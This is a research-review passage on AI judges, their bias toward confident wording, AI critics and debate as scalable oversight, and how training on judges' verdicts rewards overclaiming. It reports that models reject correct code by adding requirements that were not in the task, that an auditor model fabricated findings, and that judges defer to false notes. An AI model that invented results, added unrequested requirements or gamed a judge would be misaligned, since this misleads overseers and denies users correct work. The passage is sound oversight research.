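Newer judges do not always trust a citation, though. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, by adding fake citations to either the better or the worse answer. A fake citation tended to count against the answer that contained it, so judges did worse when it was in the better answer. Yin and colleagues seemingly found the opposite, perhaps because their wrong answers also had scholarly language and named institutions, which may be harder to dismiss than a bare reference, and because some of the citations in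 the later test were implausible.

The effect of length has also reversed, since GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding and all five of the 2026 judges penalised it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length preferences differed between model families. Three of its five judges preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and the Claude judge preferred shorter ones. All of them still chose a complete answer over a truncated one in at least 88 per cent of cases. A confident answer is often shorter because it has no hedges, so a judge that penalises padding could appear to favour confidence.

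Lukassen and colleagues tested emotional tone, which is the closest they came to varying confidence. Tone still sways current judges, but a cheerful or angry answer isn't necessarily a confident one.

Fluency is the hardest feature to isolate, because making text smoother usually changes something else too. The most relevant evidence is indirect. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether AI raters could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading the accompanying explanations. On school mathematics, one small model's explanations led raters to catch 72 per cent of the wrong answers they had accepted before seeing any explanation. After the model was trained on preferences, its explanations led them to catch only 60 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all the explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers,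 but it could also have changed their content.

In ordinary answers, where all these features occur together, judges tend to prefer both assertiveness and caution. *JudgeProfile* (2026) measured how well attributes of an answer predict a judge's preference. Assertiveness predicted it with 64.9 per cent accuracy, qualification with 64.6 per cent and acknowledging limitations with 58.5 per cent. All three counted in the answer's favour. These figures can't separate the effect of wording from that of quality, because good answers probably tend to be both direct and properly qualified.

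### When the hedge is warranted

There is a good case that most of these preferences are not a bias. If the judge has a reference answer that says "Jupiter", then "I think it's Jupiter" understates what is known, and a good editor would also prefer the plain version. On this view, the 1,276 choices in the retest are not errors, or at worst the judges overlooked that the instructions asked only about correctness.

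The objection applies to tie-breaking and much of the hedging penalty, but not to overrides, because a wrong answer is wrong however it is worded. To show that a judge favors overstatement, a test needs evidence that justifies the hedged claim but not the plain one.

EMBER, the retest and the confidence test by Yin and colleagues do not meet this condition, because all their questions have known answers. The hiring study does not meet it either, because its hedges are unrelated to evidence. Fein and colleagues come closer by separating the questions that a reward model gets right from those it gets wrong, although this reflects the model's own knowledge rather than what a piece of evidence supports. Some doubt would be appropriate on the questions the model gets wrong, but Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of the correct answer almost as often on the MMLU questions it got wrong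 (98.6 per cent) as on those it got right (99.7 per cent).

Two tests described earlier do meet the condition. In ForceBench's pairs on certainty, the passage supports the hedged claim but not the flat one, and Chen and colleagues removed hedges that the evidence required. The failures on ForceBench look more like inattention than a preference for confident wording, because judges that failed when asked whether the evidence warranted the claim nearly always gave both claims the same score. But both tests had the judge score each claim separately, so neither could show whether judges favor confident wording when they have to break a tie.

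The missing experiment would show a judge both claims side by side and change only the evidence.

| Evidence | "The drug reduces strokes" | "The drug may reduce strokes" |
|---|---|---|
| A large, well-run trial with a clear reduction | Warranted | Understated |
| A small pilot study with an uncertain result | Overclaim | Warranted |

Let $p_s$ be the share of cases in which the judge chooses the confident claim when the evidence is strong, and $p_w$ the share when it is weak. A perfect judge has $p_s = 1$ and $p_w = 0$, while a judge that always chooses the confident claim has 1 for both. The difference $p_s - p_w$ therefore measures how much the judge responds to the evidence. The retest measured something like $p_s$ and found 99.7 per cent, which is equally consistent with either judge.

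The tester would show each pair in both orders, allow ties, and keep the two claims similar in length and free of citations. People who know the field would check the pairs first, as in the earlier paired tests. Having the AI judge rate the same claims one at a time would then show how much of any bias comes from comparing them.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept statements from an AI partner. When the researchers hedged all the incorrect statements and none of the correct ones, acceptance of the incorrect statements fell from 59 to 34 per cent, while acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed. When the system's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, about 31 per cent of them landed on correct statements. Acceptance of those statements fell from 87 to 49 per cent, although the differences in this version were not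 statistically significant. Hedges help readers only when they mark the statements that warrant doubt, and an AI judge that ignores hedges altogether loses useful information.

### Does reasoning first help?

Reasoning before the verdict seems to help a judge resist some distractions, but the results for confident wording are worse. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen 3 models with and without a reasoning step. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model's consistency rose from 73.9 to 83.5 per cent when the wrong answer was padded. Its consistency also rose in tests of answer order and of claims about what most people prefer. The paper did not test confident wording.

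*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested how confident wording affects AI judges by making one of two candidate answers more assertive. With an ordinary prompt, this shifted the outcome probability towards that answer by 0.04 to 0.11. The shift was larger, at 0.08 to 0.14, when the judge followed a structured chain of thought. A judge that works through headings such as fluency and authority can apparently credit the assertive tone under each one. With another protocol, called PBP, the shift was at most 0.02.

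Gathering evidence does not fully protect judges either. In the study by Brown and colleagues, the two Claude judges were somewhat more likely to give in to a false note when they had investigated for longer, possibly because difficult cases take longer and are easier to get wrong. In 67 to 75 per cent of their harmful changes of verdict, they had found the right evidence and stated the right conclusion before deferring to the note.

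These results are compatible if reasoning helps mainly when it turns up a fact that settles the question. Working through a sum exposes a wrong answer, however long that answer is. If the reasoning turns up nothing about how strong a claim should be, the judge can more easily justify the impression it already had.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Explicitly asking judges whether the evidence warrants the claim roughly halved their failures on ForceBench. Warning them about the bias helps less but is still useful. When Yin and colleagues told judges to beware of assertive phrasing, errors on the confidence test fell from 38 to 20 out of 500 for gpt-oss-120b and from 36 to 18 for Gemma 4, while Opus 4.6 stayed at five. Having the judge criticise its first verdict and decide again worked about equally well. The warning worked better against fake authority, correcting 62 of Opus 4.6's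 106 errors, while self-criticism corrected 28. When criticising its verdict, the judge often recognised that a citation was invented but still called the verdict unbiased.

These gains may overstate how much the judges improved, because the confident answer was wrong in every pair. A judge that responded to the warning by distrusting all confident answers would also have scored higher. The experiment with strong and weak evidence would reveal this, since $p_s$ would fall along with $p_w$. The older, simpler warning in EMBER, that the phrases "may be deceiving", helped only partly, as did a chain of thought. In the hiring study, three methods of reducing the bias narrowed the gap overall, but in some models the preference persisted or grew stronger.

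The grading criteria can also favour confident wording. Jayarao and colleagues found that detailed rubrics raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on safety questions from 84.2 to 95.3 per cent, a larger gain than reasoning produced. Those rubrics list hedging as a fault. Penalising it may be appropriate when the model should refuse a request outright, but in a rubric for research summaries it would reward overclaims.

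In the retest, the judge nearly always preferred the confident answer when comparing pairs, but showed no such preference when it marked each answer alone. Scoring answers singly did not remove the preference in the hiring study, in EMBER or with the reward models, where hedged answers still got lower marks. This is probably because the judge in the retest answered a yes-or-no question and had a reference to settle it. An open scale for quality lets style affect the mark, so single scoring should work best with a narrow question, such as whether the passage supports the claim exactly as worded.

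**Rewriting both answers in one style.** This sounds like the obvious cure, but the closest measurements are discouraging. Zhu and colleagues rewrote explanations in a structured, a professional and a simplified style, then measured how well AI raters could judge the answers. Their measure averages the raters' accuracy over four groups, so that agreeing with everything earns no credit:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}\right).$$

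The first two groups are wrong answers that the rater had accepted (FP) or rejected (TN) before seeing the explanation, and the other two are right answers that it had rejected (FN) or accepted (TP). A score of 0.5 is chance level. The three styles changed the score by −0.080 to +0.043, and all three lowered it on school mathematics.

Adding hedges to the explanations in which a model had the least confidence usually raised the score by less than 0.02. Hedging every explanation worked at least as well, because a model's confidence was often a poor guide to whether it was wrong. New information helped more. Comparing an answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointing out where they disagreed raised the score on mathematics by 0.024 to 0.083. On factual questions, having a stronger model check each statement and mark the errors raised it by 0.026 to 0.086.

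Rewriting answers before they are judged can also hide overclaims. A hedge is part of the claim, so putting both answers into the same confident style removes the difference that the judge is supposed to assess. Belem and colleagues found that models are poor at preserving hedges, even when told to. A safer method would standardise only formatting, length and citations, then check that every qualifier, such as "may" or "in children", is still there.

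**Changing the model.** Developers with access to a reward model's internals can remove some of the preference directly. Fein and colleagues averaged the model's internal representations of hedged answers and of plain ones, and took the difference as a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length 1. They then subtracted that direction from the representation $\mathbf{h}$ of each new answer before scoring it:

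$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

The average penalty for hedging a right answer fell from 22.6 points to about zero, and accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1 per cent. With the general preference for plain statements gone, Skywork-Llama-8B's preference began to depend on whether it got the question right. It preferred the plain version for 65 per cent of the MMLU questions it got right, but for only about a third of those it got wrong.

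## Supervising stronger models with AI critics and debate

A developer can warn an AI judge about confident wording, but the judge still has to find the limitation that a claim leaves out. This is harder when a stronger model wrote the claim or the evidence runs to hundreds of pages. Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems whose work is too difficult or plentiful for people to check unaided. Many of its methods use a second AI model to look for faults.

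AI critics and debate rely on faults being easier to confirm than to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. A second model objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by citing the documentation of a library it uses, and the second replies that the documentation is for a different version. A person can settle the dispute by looking up which version the system runs, without understanding the rest of the program.

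A judge can check some overclaims the same way. If a report says that a drug prevented seizures in all 40 trials it cites, the judge may not have time to read them all, but it can read the one trial that a critic names as an exception.

### Critique, consultancy and debate

In critique, one model answers a question, a critic looks for faults in the answer, and a judge reads both the answer and the critique. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, usually over several rounds, and the judge decides between them.

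How well consultancy compares with debate depends on who chooses the positions. In many experiments, the researchers assign them, so the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time, with no opponent to point out the errors. Consultancy does better if the consultant can argue for the answer it thinks is right.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a safety method. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges who could not read the passage a question was about. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains when judges could see everything, which suggests that some of debate's advantage came from giving judges access to hidden text. Elasky, Nakasako and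 Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, review this history and test when a critic helps a judge that can already see the whole problem.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues compared consultancy with debate on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. In each puzzle, a model infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A strong model answered each problem, then argued for its answer in both consultancy and debate. In debate, a critic running on the same model also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct, and hidden tests or an exact solution showed whether the judge was right.

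The gains in the table are in macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 on correct answers and its F1 on incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

| Strong model, then judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers: consultancy, debate | Correct verdicts that the judge checked for itself: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
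| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 points | 16.0%, 8.7% | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 18.3%, 8.3% | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 27.7%, 18.5% | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 points | 13.5%, 13.5% | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 points | 13.3%, 14.9% | 67%, 53% |

Debate beat consultancy in the first three pairings, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Chance could explain the differences in the other two. After a debate, the first three judges still accepted between 22 and 47 per cent of the wrong answers.

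Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's points instead of simply repeating them. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own, so the critic's ability largely determined how well the judge did.

One program in the study had to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The critic pointed out that three nodes can't produce a total below 5, but the program accepted any total from 3 upward. The judge confirmed the fault by constructing a test case. In one failure, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly replied that the program treats zero as a special case, and accepted the program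 with a stated confidence of 0.99.

The two conditions held together in three pairings and failed together in the other two, so the study cannot show whether either is enough by itself. A language model also labeled which verdicts counted as checked, and no person verified the labels.

The gain depends on how well the judge does without a critic. In the first pairing, a simpler judge prompt cut the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and using the 122B model as the judge cut it to 3.3. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. The score with debate stayed between 0.833 and 0.847, while the score with consultancy rose. A developer who can use a better judge may gain little from adding a critic.

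Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. With the Claude models, a single critique cost $0.76 per puzzle and a full debate cost $1.55. On code, a second consultant with its own answer could not replace the critic. It made no clear difference to the 35B judge and lowered the 4B judge's score.

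### Human and AI judges of factual debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on factual claims, which a judge cannot check by tracing a program. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed.

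Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = .028, meaning that a change this large would be unlikely by chance alone). Accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The evidence that debate is better than consultancy is weaker than the evidence that debate helped. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, chance could explain the difference between their final scores. The 57.6 per cent accuracy after debate is also low, since guessing would give 50.

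The AI judges started with much higher accuracy and gained inconsistently.

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

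Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell after both debate and consultancy, but only the fall after consultancy, from 84.38 to 76.56 per cent, was statistically significant (p = .041). Gemma, a much smaller model, did no better than guessing after the debates.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and the AI judges probably knew most of these facts already. This fits the results for code, where a good critic supplied a test case the judge had not thought of. In a factual debate with no sources to consult, a judge can only weigh one argument against the other, so confident wording is more likely to sway it.

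Weak judges may do better when the models cooperate rather than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. The weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher on average than with debate, but two stronger tiers of judges scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. These figures come from a single pair of models.

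### Whether the results carry over to overclaims

Elasky and colleagues tested only code and logic, and they describe wider use as a hypothesis. A critic can help with overclaims only if four premises hold.

**The critic is better than the judge at recognising overclaims.** The size of this gap is unknown because the studies of overclaims described so far mostly measured judges. It may be small when the evidence is one short passage. Judges on ForceBench did better when asked what the passage warrants, so a better question may give a judge much of what a critic would add. A critic has more to offer when the limit on what the evidence supports is somewhere in a long set of documents.

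A judge can often check a critic's point more easily when it concerns an overclaim than when it concerns code. The critic can quote the words that limit the evidence, such as "in children" or "as of 2019". A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the source, and the judge only has to compare it with the claim. ForceBench's human reviewers marked a deciding span of text in every pair, so a critic could object to each of those overclaims in this way.

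Debate depends on there being a right answer for the critic to find, and it can make the judge less accurate when the answer key is faulty. On BigCodeBench, an older set of programming tasks, the judge's false-positive rate was 90 per cent with debate, compared with 30 per cent when it saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to unclear instructions and faulty tests, and their automated review flagged problems in 57 per cent of the tasks. Labels for overclaims are less settled than tests for programs because people often disagree about them. A capable critic could therefore often find an interpretation that makes a fair claim look too strong.

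Some overclaims have a short refutation. If a claim drops one qualification, a critic can point to the missing words. But many important overclaims are about the overall strength of a large body of evidence, and no single sentence refutes them.

### Overclaims with no short refutation

Suppose a review of 200 studies reports strong evidence that a diet prevents diabetes, when the evidence is only moderate. Some of the trials were small, some lost many participants, and some measured weight instead of diabetes. The review gives each of these trials slightly too much credit. If a critic objects to one study, the review's author can reply that the conclusion would stand without it. That reply may be correct for every study, even though the problems together undermine the conclusion.

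*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses similar imbalances. For some questions, an honest debater has to reveal many pieces of evidence to prove the answer, while a dishonest one only has to withhold them. A misleading argument can also sound plausible and take so long to refute that the judge loses patience and relies on a first impression.

A harder problem arises when the critic cannot find the fault. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", which they had encountered in experiments with human debaters on physics questions. An obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through many steps, nearly all of them correct. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault.

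Their simplest example uses a number too large for anyone to factor, although a quick test proves that it is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then split each range again, and the honest debater still cannot say which claim is false.

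A long argument with a mistake that the opposing debater can't locate looks to the judge much like a sound argument whose opponent wrongly insists that it contains one. Spot checks help little. If two of 200 steps are wrong, a judge that checks 20 at random has only a 19 per cent chance of finding an error.

The diet review differs slightly from an obfuscated argument because a critic can identify its small faults, but it is hard to show that they add up to a serious one. In both cases, nearly every step passes when checked on its own, so a judge that looks only at single steps will accept the conclusion. A critic's failure to refute such a claim is therefore weak evidence that the claim is warranted.

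Barnes and Christiano also encountered arguments in which every claim was correct but the overall implication was misleading. Overclaims in research reports often have this form, as when a report combines separate findings into a conclusion that none of them tested. Barnes and Christiano responded by letting debaters dispute the inference itself, asking which answer is better given everything stated in that round. A critic of overclaims could likewise accept every finding and object only to the conclusion. This would help with the diet review, but it does not solve obfuscated arguments, for which Barnes and Christiano had no remedy.

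### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which nobody has to find the flaw.

1. One model, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims.
2. A second model, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
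4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

Let $\hat{p}$ be the estimator's probability for the final subclaim, and let $z$ be 1 if the person judges it true and 0 if false. The prover's choice $a$ is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round, the prover receives

$$a\,(z-\hat{p}),$$

and the estimator loses the same amount. Earlier rounds reward the prover for correctly predicting inconsistencies in the estimator's probabilities.

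Suppose an argument has ten simple subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one at random and challenges its probability as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The prover can gain on average only by using information about the subclaims that the estimator has missed, so a flaw that neither model can identify gives it no advantage.

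But an estimator can also cast doubt on a sound argument. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, so a lower $\rho$ means a more robust argument.

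For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of those positive findings are wrong, so $\rho = 4$. A 5 per cent chance of error in each study therefore leaves at most a 20 per cent chance that the majority is wrong. But an argument with 100 steps that must all be correct has $\rho = 100$, so a 1 per cent chance of error in each step could remove all confidence in the conclusion.

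Some claims about large bodies of evidence therefore suit this kind of debate. But in the example, the stable claim is that most studies find the drug effective. "The drug is effective" is a stronger claim, and counting studies does not support it if the studies share a bias.

If a prover has only unstable arguments for a claim, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true, because it cannot distinguish a sound unstable argument from an obfuscated one. Someone using it to check for overclaims would therefore sometimes get false alarms. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this caution, arguing that people should distrust conclusions that depend on the exact values of many imprecise judgments.

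The protocol's guarantee is a mathematical result, and the protocol still needs testing with language models. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so a judge can still be wrong on any one of them. The paper's current version, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The protocol's final step relies on human judgment, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors for future work. If most people mistake an association for a cause, they could still approve a causal claim that the evidence doesn't support at the end of a debate.

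### Critics that overclaim

A criticism is also a claim, and its evidence is the text it criticises. Elasky and colleagues published counts that show how often their AI critics objected to wrong answers and how often the answers they objected to were wrong.

| Critic | Task | Wrong answers it objected to | Objections to answers that were really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logic | 78% | 97% |
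| Claude Opus 4.6 | Logic | 49% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Code | 73% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Code | 47% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 63% | 67% |

The last column overstates the critics' skill, because a critic can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Critics raised false objections more often on code, where an incorrect trace through a program can convince a judge that does not run it. In one case, the critic skipped a line that lowers a counter and concluded that a correct program failed. When the proposer pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated its trace.

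*PRISM* measures how often reviews of 600 machine-learning papers allege invalid flaws. A model checks each alleged flaw against the paper and labels it invalid if it is fabricated, rests on a misreading or makes an unreasonable request. The share of invalid flaws ranged from about 3.6 per cent for one automated reviewer, Reviewer2, to 16.2 per cent for another, CycleReviewer. Both are lower bounds, because the checking model tends to accept vague criticisms. Reviewer2 also found 64 per cent of the known critical flaws, compared with 31 per cent for human reviews, so a critic can be thorough without alleging many invalid flaws.

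These figures don't show how often critics exaggerate real flaws. A reviewer might say that a missing experiment invalidates a paper's conclusion when it only narrows it, and *PRISM* would count the flaw as valid. The benchmark applies the label "overstated" only to reviewers' claims about a paper's novelty. The current version gives that label 1 point on a scale from −2 to 2, which treats an overclaim as partly supported. Novelty assessment is also the least reliable part of the benchmark. Only 42 per cent of the novelty claims were validly extracted, and the retrieved literature was sufficient to judge only 17 per cent of claims.

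An AI critic's objection can be valid even if nobody else has raised it. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examined 100 AI criticisms that matched no limitation in its reference list. The researchers judged 40 to be real but more specific than the list and another 27 to be plausible. A further 20 repeated limitations that the criticized paper already stated. A critic of overclaims that makes this last mistake will accuse writers of omitting qualifications that are in the text.

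A model given too much material at once may also invent findings. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model searched large batches of documents for out-of-place phrases that the researchers had planted. It found 4 of 144 and reported others that were in none of the documents, including "telepathic squirrel". The invented phrases had the same absurd style as the planted ones, so the model had apparently inferred what kind of answer the researchers expected.

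Adding critics does not reliably solve the problem. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the finding, all endorsed a reported security flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code by confidently adding requirements that weren't in the task. A critic checking for overclaims could similarly demand a hedge that is unnecessary given the evidence. Claims can't be run like programs, so the closest substitute for a test is to make the critic quote the words in the evidence that the claim exceeds.

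### Testing a critic before relying on it

Elasky and colleagues advise developers to compare the critic with the unaided judge on a small labelled sample before using debate. For overclaims, the sample could be pairs of warranted claims and overclaims from the relevant field, built as described earlier. The test has four parts.

1. The judge labels every claim alone, using a prompt that asks whether the evidence warrants the claim as worded.
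2. The critic labels the same claims and quotes the evidence for each objection. A program discards any objection whose quotation is not in the evidence.
3. The judge labels the claims again with the critic's comments.
4. The judge labels the warranted claims once more, this time with false objections that the tester has written. One might say that a trial included only children when it included patients of all ages.

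The last part is necessary because a judge that accepts everything can look as good as one that checks. The invented results below are for two judges that use the same critic on 100 overclaims and 100 warranted claims.

| | Critic alone | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaims caught without the critic | – | 60 | 60 |
| Overclaims caught with the critic | 80 | 79 | 79 |
| False alarms with the critic | 10 | 9 | 10 |
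| Warranted claims rejected after a planted false objection | – | 12 | 70 |

Both judges catch 19 more overclaims with the critic, but Judge B rejects most warranted claims when someone gives it a false reason to reject them. If the critic later starts inventing faults, perhaps because the documents are longer, Judge B will repeat most of those errors. A developer using Judge B would do better to improve the judge or to use the critic's labels directly and have a person review them.

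The tester should also plant cases where an overclaim has been wrongly approved, because the critics in the code and logic study missed real faults more often than they reported false ones. Claims that rest on many documents need a separate sample, labeled by people who have read all the evidence. A critic that is good at spotting missing qualifications may still judge those claims badly, so its failure to object to one is a poor reason to skip human review.

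## Training a model on a judge's verdicts

Developers also use judges to train the model that writes the texts being judged, and training changes the model in whatever direction raises its score. A training run can involve far more verdicts than anyone could read, so the model may pick up a judge's preferences before anyone notices them.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

One method starts with comparisons. People or an AI judge choose the better of two answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, this training minimises

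$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. When people make the comparisons, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An AI judge can also read each new answer during training, with its verdict serving directly as the reward, a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

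A common training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, give its formula. An answer with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ answers has the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

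Suppose a model gives four equally good answers, and the judge scores the two plain ones 0.80 and the two hedged ones 0.78. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.79, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, 0.01, so the plain answers get advantages of about +1 and the hedged ones about −1. Two right answers scoring 1 and two wrong ones scoring 0 would get the same advantages. When nothing else separates the answers, a 0.02 penalty for hedging therefore affects training as strongly as the difference between right and wrong. In an evaluation, the same penalty would lower a model's average score by at most 0.02. Some versions of GRPO omit the division by the standard deviation, which keeps the effect on training proportional to the gap in scores.

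Consistent errors also do more damage in training than random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) planted both kinds in a program that checked arithmetic answers. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. When the program also accepted answers close to the correct one, by about step 50 it was approving nearly every wrong answer, and progress stalled. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer produced fewer errors at the start but a worse final result. A judge that passes slight overclaims and marks down slight understatements makes a one-sided error of this kind, although arithmetic is only a loose analogy. Gupta and Joshi reach the same general conclusion, that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate.

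In most of their failures, the judges in ForceBench gave the warranted claim and the overclaim the same score. Equal scores give neither claim an advantage in training, so these failures would neither encourage overclaiming nor correct it. But if the reward also includes another criterion, such as clarity, the wording that scores higher on that criterion will be reinforced.

### A win rate from the hedging retest

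The rates in Datta and Baitalik's retest show how strong the push could be when a judge compares answers in pairs. Suppose two models give the same answer to every question and are right 80 per cent of the time, but one never hedges and the other always does.

| | Share of questions | Confident model wins | Hedging model wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80% | 1,276 of 1,280 | 0 of 1,280 | 4 of 1,280 |
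| Both wrong | 20% | 116 of 1,280 | 30 of 1,280 | 1,134 of 1,280 |
| All questions | 100% | 81.6% | 0.5% | 18.0% |

The confident model's total win rate is 0.8 × 1,276/1,280 + 0.2 × 116/1,280, or about 82 per cent. A developer who saw only the win rates would think it was much better, though it has no information that the other model lacks.

The confident model could win more comparisons even if it were much less accurate. Suppose it correctly answers only half of the questions that the hedging model gets right, and none of the others, which makes it 40 per cent accurate. The judge nearly always picks a hedged right answer over a confident wrong one, so the hedging model wins 40.4 per cent of the comparisons, but the confident model wins 41.8 per cent.

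Training on such comparisons would still reward accuracy, because a right answer beats a wrong one to the same question. But it would also remove hedges from both right and wrong answers, even when the evidence called for them.

The calculation assumes that the retest's rates, which come from one older judge's verdicts on short factual answers, apply to every question. Research summaries might produce very different rates. Few models always hedge or never hedge. The result also depends on the form of the verdict. When the same judge marked answers one at a time, it accepted nearly all the correct ones, hedged or not, so a reward based on those marks would barely encourage or discourage hedging in correct answers.

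Comparisons can still be a good way to rank models. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy. This is compatible with the example, where accuracy is equal by design and only the wording can decide the outcome. Models in a real ranking usually differ in accuracy, and perhaps differ less in how often they hedge.

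### What training does to expressed confidence

Most of the direct evidence that preference training makes models sound more certain is from 2024. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Models trained with RLHF used more emphatic expressions than hedges, while base models and models trained only to follow instructions used more hedges. The human raters behind the preference data did not favor emphatic texts, but they rejected hedged texts more often, so the reward model may have learned from them to score hedges low.

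Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found the same tendency in numerical confidence. They asked models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before preference training and mostly high afterwards. To look for a cause, they made two copies of each answer and attached a random high rating (7 to 10) to one and a low one (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high rating, even when the answer was the worse one in the original data.

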